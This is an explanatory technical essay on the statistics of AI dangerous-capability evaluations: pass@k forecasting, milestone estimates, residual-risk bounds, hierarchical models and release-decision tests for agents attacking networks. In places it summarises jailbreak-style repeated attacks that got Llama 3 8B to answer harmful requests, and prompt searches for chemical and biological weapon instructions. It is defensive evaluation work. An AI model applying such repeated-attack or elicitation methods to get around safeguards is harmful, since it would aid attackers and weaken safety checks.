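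COCO combines runs on shifted and rotated versions of the same function, assuming they are equally difficult. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (Kerschke and Trautmann, 2017) calls this "very questionable" because the versions can differ greatly, and recommends at least five to ten runs on each. For agents, networks with different flaws are separate tasks, and each needs its own cost per success, but copies of one network that differ only in their passwords can probably count as one task.

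## Estimating success rates too low to observe

If an agent succeeds on one run in 10,000 and each run costs $100, an evaluator would have to spend about $1 million to see one success, which few could afford. But if users of a popular model make a million attempts, about 100 will succeed. The evaluator has to judge that risk from perhaps a few hundred runs.

For a single task with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in any number k of independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the only difficulty is that p is uncertain. For a suite, having many tasks does not, in general, make up for having few runs on each, even though 1,000 tasks with 16 runs each make 16,000 runs.

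### What the counts leave open

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent twice on each task in two very large suites. In suite A, a quarter of the tasks are impossible and the agent solves each of the others with probability 2/3. In suite B, the agent always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 1/3. In both suites, the agent has no successes on a third of the tasks, one on a third and two on a third. Yet pass@10 is 75% for suite A and 99% for suite B. Adding more tasks with two runs each would not distinguish the suites, but a third run on each task would, because 28% of the tasks in A would then have no successes, compared with 22% in B.

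Singh and Singh prove that this happens for any number of runs. On a task with success probability p, the chance of c successes in n runs is a polynomial in p of degree n. The pooled counts from many tasks therefore determine only the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. The chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, contains powers up to pᵏ. If k is larger than n, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ depends on averages of higher powers, which the counts do not determine. There are exceptions, such as a suite on which the agent never succeeds however many tasks the evaluator adds.

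In practice, the missing information is mostly about tasks with success rates between 1/k and 1/n. An agent with a 0.5% success rate and one with a 0.001% success rate will both usually fail all of n = 16 runs. Within k = 1,000 attempts, however, the first has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second has a 1% chance.

Singh and Singh examined how much this matters using data released with *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which language models attempted each problem 10,000 times. They calculated how much one could learn about the results of 1,000 attempts per problem from only 16, assuming an unlimited number of similar problems.

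| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range that 16 attempts allow | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 183 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 |
| School mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 |

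These factors describe the share of problems left unsolved. If the problems were attacks, the share solved would matter more. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, the share solved is between 92% and almost 100%, and a difference within that range hardly affects the decision. In the programming case, the share solved is between 22% and 50%, and a difference within that range might affect the decision.

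With 64 attempts per problem, the ranges for competition mathematics narrow to a width of about 3% of their lower ends, and the other two almost vanish. An evaluator who cares about large k should therefore usually run each task more times before adding tasks.

### A bound that needs no model

Singh and Singh also give a simple bound on the share of tasks that k attempts leave unsolved. The evaluator makes n runs on each of a random sample of tasks, counts the tasks with no success, and calculates an exact 95% interval from a to b for the share of such tasks in the whole population. Then, for any k of at least n,

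a^(k/n) ≤ share unsolved after k attempts ≤ b

The upper limit holds because extra attempts cannot make a solved task unsolved. The lower limit comes from the case where every task is equally hard, because the unsolved share falls fastest then.

Suppose an evaluator makes 16 runs on each of 100 tasks and 80 tasks have no success. The interval for the unsolved share is 71% to 87%. For 160 attempts, k/n is 10, so the lower limit falls to 0.71^10, or about 3%, while the upper limit stays at 87%. Pass@160 is therefore between 13% and 97%. This range is too wide to be reassuring, but it holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

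The bound is more useful when every run on the 100 tasks fails. Pass@160 is then at most 31%, the same limit that 1,600 failed runs on one task would give at that confidence. However, this limit applies to the average over the population of tasks, so persistent attackers could still always succeed at three tasks in ten.

### Extending the curve with a power law

Most researchers who need a narrower answer assume a shape for the curve. Brown and colleagues found that pass@k often rose smoothly across several orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. They fitted curves of the form

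−ln(pass@k) = a × k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 100%, the left side is about equal to the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half.

This is surprising, because the chance that all k attempts at a single problem fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which eventually falls much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace the slower decline to the mix of problems. The easier ones tend to be solved first, so those that remain are increasingly hard. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate across problems follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so b is 1.

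A power-law forecast thus rests on an assumption about tasks whose success rates are too low to measure. In a case Schaeffer and colleagues describe, attackers who repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts. Because no extremely hard requests remained, the success rate rose faster than any power law, and a power-law forecast would have understated the danger. It may also be impossible to tell from the observed counts whether a power law holds. Singh and Singh construct two sets of success rates that produce identical counts with 64 runs per task, though the unsolved share follows a power law in one and falls exponentially in the other.

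Fitting the curve is also difficult. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual method, which fits a straight line to estimates of pass@k on logarithmic axes. The estimates are neither independent, since they all come from the same runs, nor equally precise. The pattern at small k also may not hold at large k. In their tests, this method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

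If an agent never succeeds, evaluators have no success curve to extrapolate. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, so an evaluator cannot use a power law to predict whether 100,000 attempts would be enough.

### Modelling how difficulty varies

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution. They choose the two parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then use the fitted distribution to calculate pass@k for any k. If the parameters are 1 and β, the result is simply

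pass@k = k / (β + k)

With β = 99, the average success rate is 1%, and the model predicts a pass@100 of 50% and a pass@1,000 of 91%. If every task had a success rate of exactly 1%, these would be 63% and almost 100%. The predictions are lower because this beta distribution includes many tasks with rates far below 1%.

The method also gives more runs to the tasks where they are most informative. When k is large, it hardly matters whether the agent solves a task on 25% or 75% of runs, because it will almost certainly succeed at least once in k attempts. The method therefore gives each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest runs.

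Kazdan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests. Each forecast used at most 10,000 runs in total, and they compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 runs per problem. Their method was generally more accurate than the power-law fit and an earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

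Fitting a beta distribution can still fail if the real success rates do not follow one. Singh and Singh fitted one to the counts from 64 runs on each school mathematics problem, without extra runs on the hard ones. The fitted distribution predicted that 1,000 attempts would leave 0.001% of problems unsolved, but data from more runs put the figure at about 0.2%. Nearly all of that came from one problem among 127, which the AI model solved on 13 of 10,000 attempts. The AI model solved each of the others more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to them could not represent the outlier.

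That error exaggerates what an attacker could do, so at worst it would cause a false alarm. On the other three sets in the table, the same model underestimated the success rate, which is the more dangerous error. For programming, it predicted that 28% of problems would be solved within 1,000 attempts, while the longer data suggested about 32%. The difference is small, but an evaluator forecasting a real attack would not have the 10,000-run data needed to detect it.

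### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

The methods above treat attempts at a task as repeats of one configuration. Attackers can also vary the prompt, and a few unusually effective prompts may account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's probability of success, which they call its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest such probability when people try many more prompts.

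The chance that a prompt produces one particular harmful sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in that sentence. Calculating it takes one pass through the model, even if the chance is one in a billion.

The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table shows this extrapolation for an invented example.

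| Number of prompts | Typical success probability of the best prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The tests covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the success rate of the best prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error across settings was still a factor of about 50.

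The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker who learns from each refusal will violate that assumption. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. An agent's success depends on many actions and on how the environment responds, so an evaluator cannot compute its probability from a single pass and must run each prompt repeatedly. In a test that measured success by sampling, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million outputs in total. At $100 per agent run, a million runs would cost $100 million.

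### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

A rare success may consist of several steps that are each fairly common. Phuong and colleagues relied on this in their 2024 test of two Gemini 1.0 models, the one with ten runs from a prepared state at each milestone. They combined the results:

P(success) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2 after 1) × P(milestone 3 after 2) × …

If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, it completes the task on average once in 10,000 runs. With 100 runs from each milestone, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 64% of the true value. An evaluator would need about 24,000 complete runs to match that precision.

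*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could solve often enough to measure directly. For each task, it compared an estimate based on 100 runs from each milestone with the success rate in 100 complete runs. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the estimate agreed with the direct result on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it would for an attacker, the true rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven tasks.

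| Task | Solved in complete runs | Milestone estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script | 3% | 0.1% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% |
| Find a Fibonacci number and use it | 29% | 25% |

The estimates were too low because agents reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, so the error could be larger for a corporate network that can be entered in many ways. The proportional error was largest where success was rarest, with an estimate about a thirtieth of the measured rate. That measured rate is itself imprecise, since it comes from three successes in 100 runs, but even the lower end of its exact confidence interval, 0.6%, is twice the upper limit of the milestone estimate.

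Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can also give a wrong estimate when one hidden factor affects every stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. Suppose an agent understands the network correctly in 10% of attacks, and that it passes both of two milestones in those attacks and neither in the rest. Testing the milestones separately would show a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the true success rate for the whole attack is 10%.

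A reassuring result can depend mostly on this assumption. On the four-milestone task where every Gemini run failed, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task. If each model's 40 runs had been complete attempts that all failed, the upper limit at the same 97.5% level would have been 8.8%, more than 200 times as high. The two limits come from different statistical methods, but most of the gap comes from multiplying the stage probabilities.

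Evaluators can reduce these errors by choosing milestones that every route must pass, such as "has administrator access" instead of "has exploited the flaw in the mail server". They can also start later stages from states that the agent reached by itself, which preserves any understanding it gained on the way. But if only two runs reach a milestone, all later runs will start from those two histories and will not be independent.

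### Letting an expert choose the next step

When an agent cannot pass even the milestones, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

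1 / (i × (i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Equivalently, choosing action i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

The penalty applies even when the agent needs no help. If almost every action on the list would make progress, the correct factor is close to 1, but the method uses at most 1/2. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the model submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, or about 1/256, because choosing the first action eight times multiplies eight factors of 1/2. On the freon task, the true rate was 91% and the estimate was 0.2%.

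Across the ten tasks, the estimates had little relation to the true rates and were always too low. A conversion table could not correct them, because an easy task with many steps can receive the same estimate as a hard task with few. For example, adding a step that prints "hello world" halves the estimate but hardly changes the task's difficulty.

The method is still useful for finding out whether success is possible. If an expert can complete an attack by selecting from the model's suggestions, the model can produce every necessary action. The evaluator should report that the model can succeed with expert guidance, and identify the steps where the expert had to look far down the list of suggestions. This result gives almost no information about how often the agent would succeed alone.

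### Estimating what a search has not found

Fuzzing researchers face a similar problem when a long campaign finds no bug. One of their tools dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

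chance of something new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

Suppose an agent fails to break into a network in each of 100 runs. It guesses passwords in 60 runs, attacks the web server in 25 and attacks the mail server in 11. In each of the other four runs, it tries a route that no other run used. The estimated chance that the next run takes a new route is 4/100, or 4%. If the agent can succeed only by a route it has not yet tried, its chance of success on the next run is at most about 4%.

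Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, where the kinds are parts or paths of a program. The residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. Triggering such a bug counts as new behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour is an upper limit on that risk. In one campaign, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

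*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. This condition is a serious limitation when attackers can together make far more attempts than the assessor.

For independent agent runs, the Good-Turing estimator rarely gives a tighter limit than the count of failures. By the rule of three, 100 failures in 100 runs put the success rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, while the Good-Turing figure of 4% has no confidence level. The estimator is more useful for judging whether more runs would reveal new behaviour. They probably would if 40 of the 100 runs had each used a route that no other run used. If all 100 had used the same three routes, the evaluator might learn more from a new scaffold or prompt than from another 100 runs.

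One unusual run can contain many new events, which can inflate the Good-Turing estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program whose hundredth input reaches a rarely used part of the code. That input raises the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their correction counts the runs that contain at least one such element, here three out of 100, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the corrected method's median error was one-fifth that of the uncorrected method. An evaluator who logs every command an agent uses should likewise count the runs that contain a command seen only once, rather than the commands themselves.

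### When the search learns as it goes

These estimates assume that the chance of each behaviour stays the same. Fuzzers such as AFL violate this assumption because they build on their earlier finds, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias and finds that estimators designed for unchanging searches substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relies on one might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

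Agent runs that each start from a fresh copy of the network are independent, but a real attacker's attempts may not be, because the attacker can learn from earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 independent runs all fail, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. Another 100 such runs would then have at most a 26% chance of producing a success. But an attacker who spent the first 1,000 attempts collecting passwords and maps of the network might now succeed 5% of the time, which gives a 99% chance of success within 100 more attempts. If the threat model includes attackers who learn, each run should let the agent keep its notes and continue for as long as an attacker could.

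### Labelling the result

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators separate what they measured from what they inferred with a model. The table does this for the suite of 100 tasks with 16 runs each, where the agent never succeeded on 80 of the tasks.

| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Pass@16 is 20%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 29% |
| Bound | Pass@160 is between 13% and 97% at 95% confidence, for tasks drawn from the same population |
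| Model-based forecast | Pass@160 is about 71% if success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 64 |

A direct estimate requires at least k runs on each task. A bound requires only its stated assumptions, such as independent runs and randomly selected tasks. A milestone calculation counts as a forecast, even when it is labeled an upper bound, because it depends on an untested model of how the stages combine.

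Every forecast should come with a test on data that the evaluator did not use to fit it. For example, the evaluator could fit the model to the first four runs of each task, forecast pass@16, and compare that with the result from all 16 runs. Failing this test is a good reason to discard the model, but passing it is weaker evidence, because the test extrapolates fourfold, from 4 attempts to 16, while the forecast for 160 attempts extrapolates tenfold. The evaluator should also report forecasts from other models that fit the counts about equally well.

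A forecast above the tolerated risk is a good reason to add safeguards or pay for more runs, but one below it should not be enough to approve an agent, because the tasks that are hardest to observe influence the answer most. To claim that an agent cannot do something, the evaluator needs a bound whose assumptions hold for the attackers in the threat model.

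## From a set of tasks to a capability

AISI built "The Last Ones" to stand for real corporate networks, so a claim about those networks depends on how the agent would do on systems that nobody tested. Evaluators usually assess such a claim by testing the agent on a suite of tasks and averaging its success rates. The average is uncertain partly because chance affects every run, and partly because a different set of tasks would have given a different average.

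### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and runs the agent N times on each. The agent's success probability p can differ from task to task. Across the population, p has mean μ, which the evaluator wants to know, and variance τ².

On any one task, the share of successful runs differs from μ for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average, which contributes τ² to the variance, and N runs may be lucky or unlucky, which contributes p(1 − p)/N. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over M independent tasks divides the sum by M:

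variance of the suite average = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the suite average and μ. If there are 40 tasks, and τ² and E[p(1 − p)] are both 0.1, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with one run per task and 5.2 with ten. More runs per task cannot reduce it below 5.0.

Treating every run as a separate task hides this limit. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error was 2.5 points when they counted all 400 runs as independent tasks, but 7.3 when they kept the runs grouped by task. You can avoid this mistake by calculating one success rate per task, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by √M, where M is the number of tasks. The result includes uncertainty from both the sampling of tasks and the randomness of runs.

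New tasks reduce both terms, but someone has to build them. For a fixed total budget, the most efficient number of runs per task is

N = √[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × E[p(1 − p)] / τ²]

If a task costs $2,500 to build and a run costs $100, the evaluator in the example should make five runs per task. A budget of $120,000 then pays for 40 tasks and gives a standard error of 5.5 points. The same budget gives 6.6 points with one run on each of 46 tasks, and 6.4 points with 20 runs on each of 26 tasks. This calculation is for the average success rate, not for pass@k.

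### These tasks or all such tasks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026) names two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs because τ² drops out of it when the claim covers only the tasks tested.

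| Runs on each of 40 tasks | Standard error for these 40 tasks | Standard error for all such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar questions. NIST found that this can happen with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

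Claims about dangerous capabilities usually concern the wider population of tasks, since attackers will meet networks that are not in the suite. But the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from that population, and hardly anyone samples hacking tasks that way. Designers tend to build tasks that are affordable and easy to grade automatically. If real networks are easier to attack than the ones in the suite, the estimated success rate will be too low, and adding more runs or more tasks of the same sort will not correct it. The evaluator should describe how the tasks were chosen and which real targets they leave out.

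### Small suites

Normal intervals fail for suites as they do for single tasks, and repeated runs can make the problem harder to see. Suppose an agent always solves 10% of the tasks in a population and never solves the others. A random suite of 20 tasks has a 12% chance of including no solvable tasks. If that happens and the evaluator makes ten runs per task, all 200 runs fail, and the normal interval for the average success rate is 0% to 0%.

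The exact 95% upper bound for 200 independent failures is 1.5%, which is also far below the true 10%. But the evaluator has sampled only 20 tasks, and the bound for 20 independent failures is 14%. This bound holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, because the worst case is a population in which the agent either always or never solves each task.

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated benchmarks in which several questions share a passage of text. A suite with several runs per task has the same structure. The normal interval was too narrow for small benchmarks, even with a standard correction for the grouping. Only the interval from a Bayesian model of the groups contained the true average about as often as it should. The test favored that model, because the researchers had used it to generate the data. Still, they make a good case against trusting the usual error bars when there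 are only a few tasks. They also point out that a large benchmark may consist of small parts. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

### Related tasks

Many suites contain tasks that resemble each other, such as ten attacks on one network or several bugs in one program. The correction for correlated runs applies here too. If each group has m tasks whose success rates have correlation ρ, a suite of M tasks gives about as much information as M / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. For example, forty tasks split evenly across four networks, with ρ = 0.3, are equivalent to about 11 independent tasks.

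Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates in GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many versions of each problem template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between samples of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent stayed about as wide as before, so the share of 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

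The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Any loss was partly because some projects have harder tasks than others, so balancing difficulty would help.

Resampling whole projects is a common way to correct an interval, but it needs enough projects. With two projects, Qiu's corrected 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Estimating ρ from other agents' results worked better. Public results from ten earlier agents predicted the increase in spread for a typical new agent to within 3%, as long as the sample included at least two projects. A team that reuses the same hacking suite for each new model could likewise estimate ρ from its old results.

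Sometimes nobody knows which tasks are related. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by text similarity before estimating performance. On tests of resistance to harmful requests, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. Text similarity is less reliable for agents, because two tasks with different descriptions may depend on the same flaw.

More tasks also cannot show how a model would perform in a scaffold that nobody tried. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 22 agent benchmarks, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models across scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability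 for models by at most 0.10. Most of the benchmarks that the paper describes in detail had only two or three scaffolds, so the size of the scaffold effect is itself uncertain. Even so, an evaluator who wants to make a claim about a model should spend some of the budget on testing it in other scaffolds.

### Hierarchical models

With five runs per task, an evaluator learns little about any one task. A hierarchical model estimates each task's success rate together with the distribution of rates across tasks, so each estimate also draws on the results of the other tasks. If the rates in the 40-task example follow a beta distribution with a mean of 28%, the estimated rate is 5% for a task with no successes in five runs and 88% for a task with five successes. These estimates are closer to the average than the observed rates of 0% and 100%, an effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage is stronger when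 success rates vary less across tasks.

NIST uses a related method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model + easiness of the task

An AI model with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time on an average task, whose easiness is 0, and 27% of the time on a task with easiness −2. The method estimates abilities as fixed quantities and treats easiness values as random draws from a bell curve. It is named for this mixture of fixed and random effects.

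NIST applied this statistical model to 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The analysis also showed differences that can't be seen in an average. Two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, had the same average score of about 83%. On questions about small tables, AI models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, they varied more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with money for more data should therefore favor new questions in the first case and repeated attempts in the second. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions, so human labels may be a poor way to choose a balanced suite.

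*HiBayES*, developed at AISI (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), is a Bayesian version for agents as well as question answering. It was first applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both. The wide interval is sensible because two domains provide very little evidence about a third.

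They also analyzed 11,650 runs by four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. On most tasks, agents either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model in which each task had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the results better than one without this extra variation. When results are all or nothing, E[p(1 − p)] is close to zero and repeated runs add little precision to the suite average. But in one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on more than a third of the tasks. A small pilot with several runs per task can show which pattern applies.

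These methods help mainly by keeping estimates stable when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* estimated how much extra reasoning helped on an agent benchmark, and found that the estimate from a hierarchical model was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the one from resampling groups of results. But these methods assume a particular shape for the distribution, and the tasks that fit that assumption worst may be the ones that matter most for safety.

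### Comparing a new model with an earlier one

A developer often wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on the market. The evaluator can test both models on the same tasks, subtract the old model's success rate from the new one's on each task, and average the differences. This comparison is much more precise than testing each model on its own suite, because task difficulty affects both models and mostly cancels out in the subtraction.

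In the 40-task example with ten runs per task, suppose the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. The standard error of the difference is 3.9 points with shared tasks and 7.4 with separate suites. The evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points with shared tasks, but the difference would have to be 21 points with separate suites. Repeated runs also help more here than when estimating a single model's average, because sharing tasks cancels much of the variation between tasks, so random variation between runs makes up more of the remaining error. With one run per task, the difference would have to be 22 points for the same chance of detection, even with shared tasks.

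Milletarì and Kundu's tests of a Qwen model before and after training show how much pairing can matter. The average score on 98 retail tasks rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, and each average had a standard error of about 4 points. The paired difference of 3.9 points had a standard error of only 0.8, which is evidence of improvement that someone comparing the two error bars would miss. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* likewise recommends reporting intervals for paired differences, and its software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items.

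### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If the new model scored 3 points higher in the 40-task comparison, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 11 points. The difference would not be significant, but the new model could still be 10 points better. A smaller suite would make a non-significant result more likely, so a developer could get a reassuring result just by using fewer tasks.

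To claim that two models are equally capable, the evaluator must first choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter, before testing. The evaluator then uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction. For a release decision, usually only an increase matters, so the evaluator can calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase and check that it is below the margin. In the example, the bound is 9.4 points, which supports the claim that the new model is less than 10 points better, but not that it is less than 5 points better.

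Ruling out a small increase requires a large suite of tasks. If the two models are equally capable, the evaluator would need about 150 shared tasks, with ten runs each, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase.

Luettgau and colleagues agree that a non-significant result is inconclusive, but they call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, without setting a margin. With little data, this rule can declare models equivalent even when a large difference remains plausible. For example, suppose an old model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and a new model in 45 of 100. Assuming every success rate was equally likely beforehand, their Bayesian intervals are 11% to 61% and 36% to 55%. The second interval is inside the first, yet the new model could easily be 30 points better. An evaluator using HiBayES should instead calculate the probability that the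 difference exceeds a stated margin.

### Testing many dangerous capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities before a release, which raises the same problem as testing many tasks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose Simes's correction in addition to Bonferroni's. Both use p-values, and a p-value here is the chance of seeing no more successes than were observed if the agent's success rate were exactly at the threshold, p0.

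With three capabilities and a 5% limit, Bonferroni's correction compares each p-value with a limit of 1.7%. Simes's test sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and checks whether any of them is at most i × 5% / m, where i is its position and m is the number of capabilities. If the p-values are 4.0%, 4.5% and 4.9%, none passes Bonferroni's test, but the third passes Simes's because its limit is 5%. Simes's test assumes that the results are independent or positively related in certain ways.

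Passing Simes's test shows only that at least one of the three capabilities is below its threshold, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model. Hochberg's procedure extends the test to separate claims about each capability, and would support all three claims here.

The right correction depends on the decision. If a developer will release a model only when every capability passes, it needs no correction to limit false reassurance. Any capability at or above its threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%. For ten capabilities with p0 = 1%, the developer can use 299 clean runs for each instead of Bonferroni's 528, which saves $229,000 at $100 per run. False alarms are the larger problem under this rule. A safe agent with a 92% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only 43%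 of the time.

A correction is important when the claims have separate consequences, for example if the developer will remove the safeguards for each capability that passes.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a test more likely to miss a real increase in capability, which is a safety problem when the test is meant to raise an alarm. An evaluator might compare a new model with an old one on ten capabilities and investigate any significant increase. Without a correction, a real increase of a given size might trigger an alarm 80% of the time. Bonferroni's correction would cut this to 50%. It is better to accept more false alarms and check each alarm with new runs.

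| Decision | Error to limit | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Release only if every capability passes | Releasing a model with any capability at or above its threshold | None |
| Remove safeguards for each capability that passes | Wrongly clearing any capability | Bonferroni or Hochberg |
| Investigate any apparent increase | Missing a real increase | None, but repeat the test after an alarm |

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything together. Shrinkage makes extreme estimates due to chance less common, but it does not guarantee that using the model will lead us to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability at most 5% of the time. It may also lower the estimate for one truly dangerous capability because the agent did badly on the others.

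### One dangerous task in a harmless average

An average success rate can hide a solvable task, just as an average pass@k can, and a confidence interval around the average won't reveal it. If an agent succeeds on all ten runs of one task in a suite of 40 and never succeeds at the others, its average is 2.5%, and the usual 95% interval extends only to about 7%. An evaluator who clears any agent below 10% would clear this one, even if the solvable task represents a flaw in widely used software.

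Comparing averages can miss the same danger. If a new model always solves one task that the old model never solved, and nothing else changes, the average over 40 tasks rises by only 2.5 percentage points, which is within a 5-point margin.

Hierarchical models can also hide the task with ten successes in ten runs. If an evaluator assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5% and little variation, the estimated success rate for that task is only 37%. The exact one-sided lower bound from the task's own runs is 74%. A model that allowed more variation between tasks would shrink the estimate toward the mean much less.

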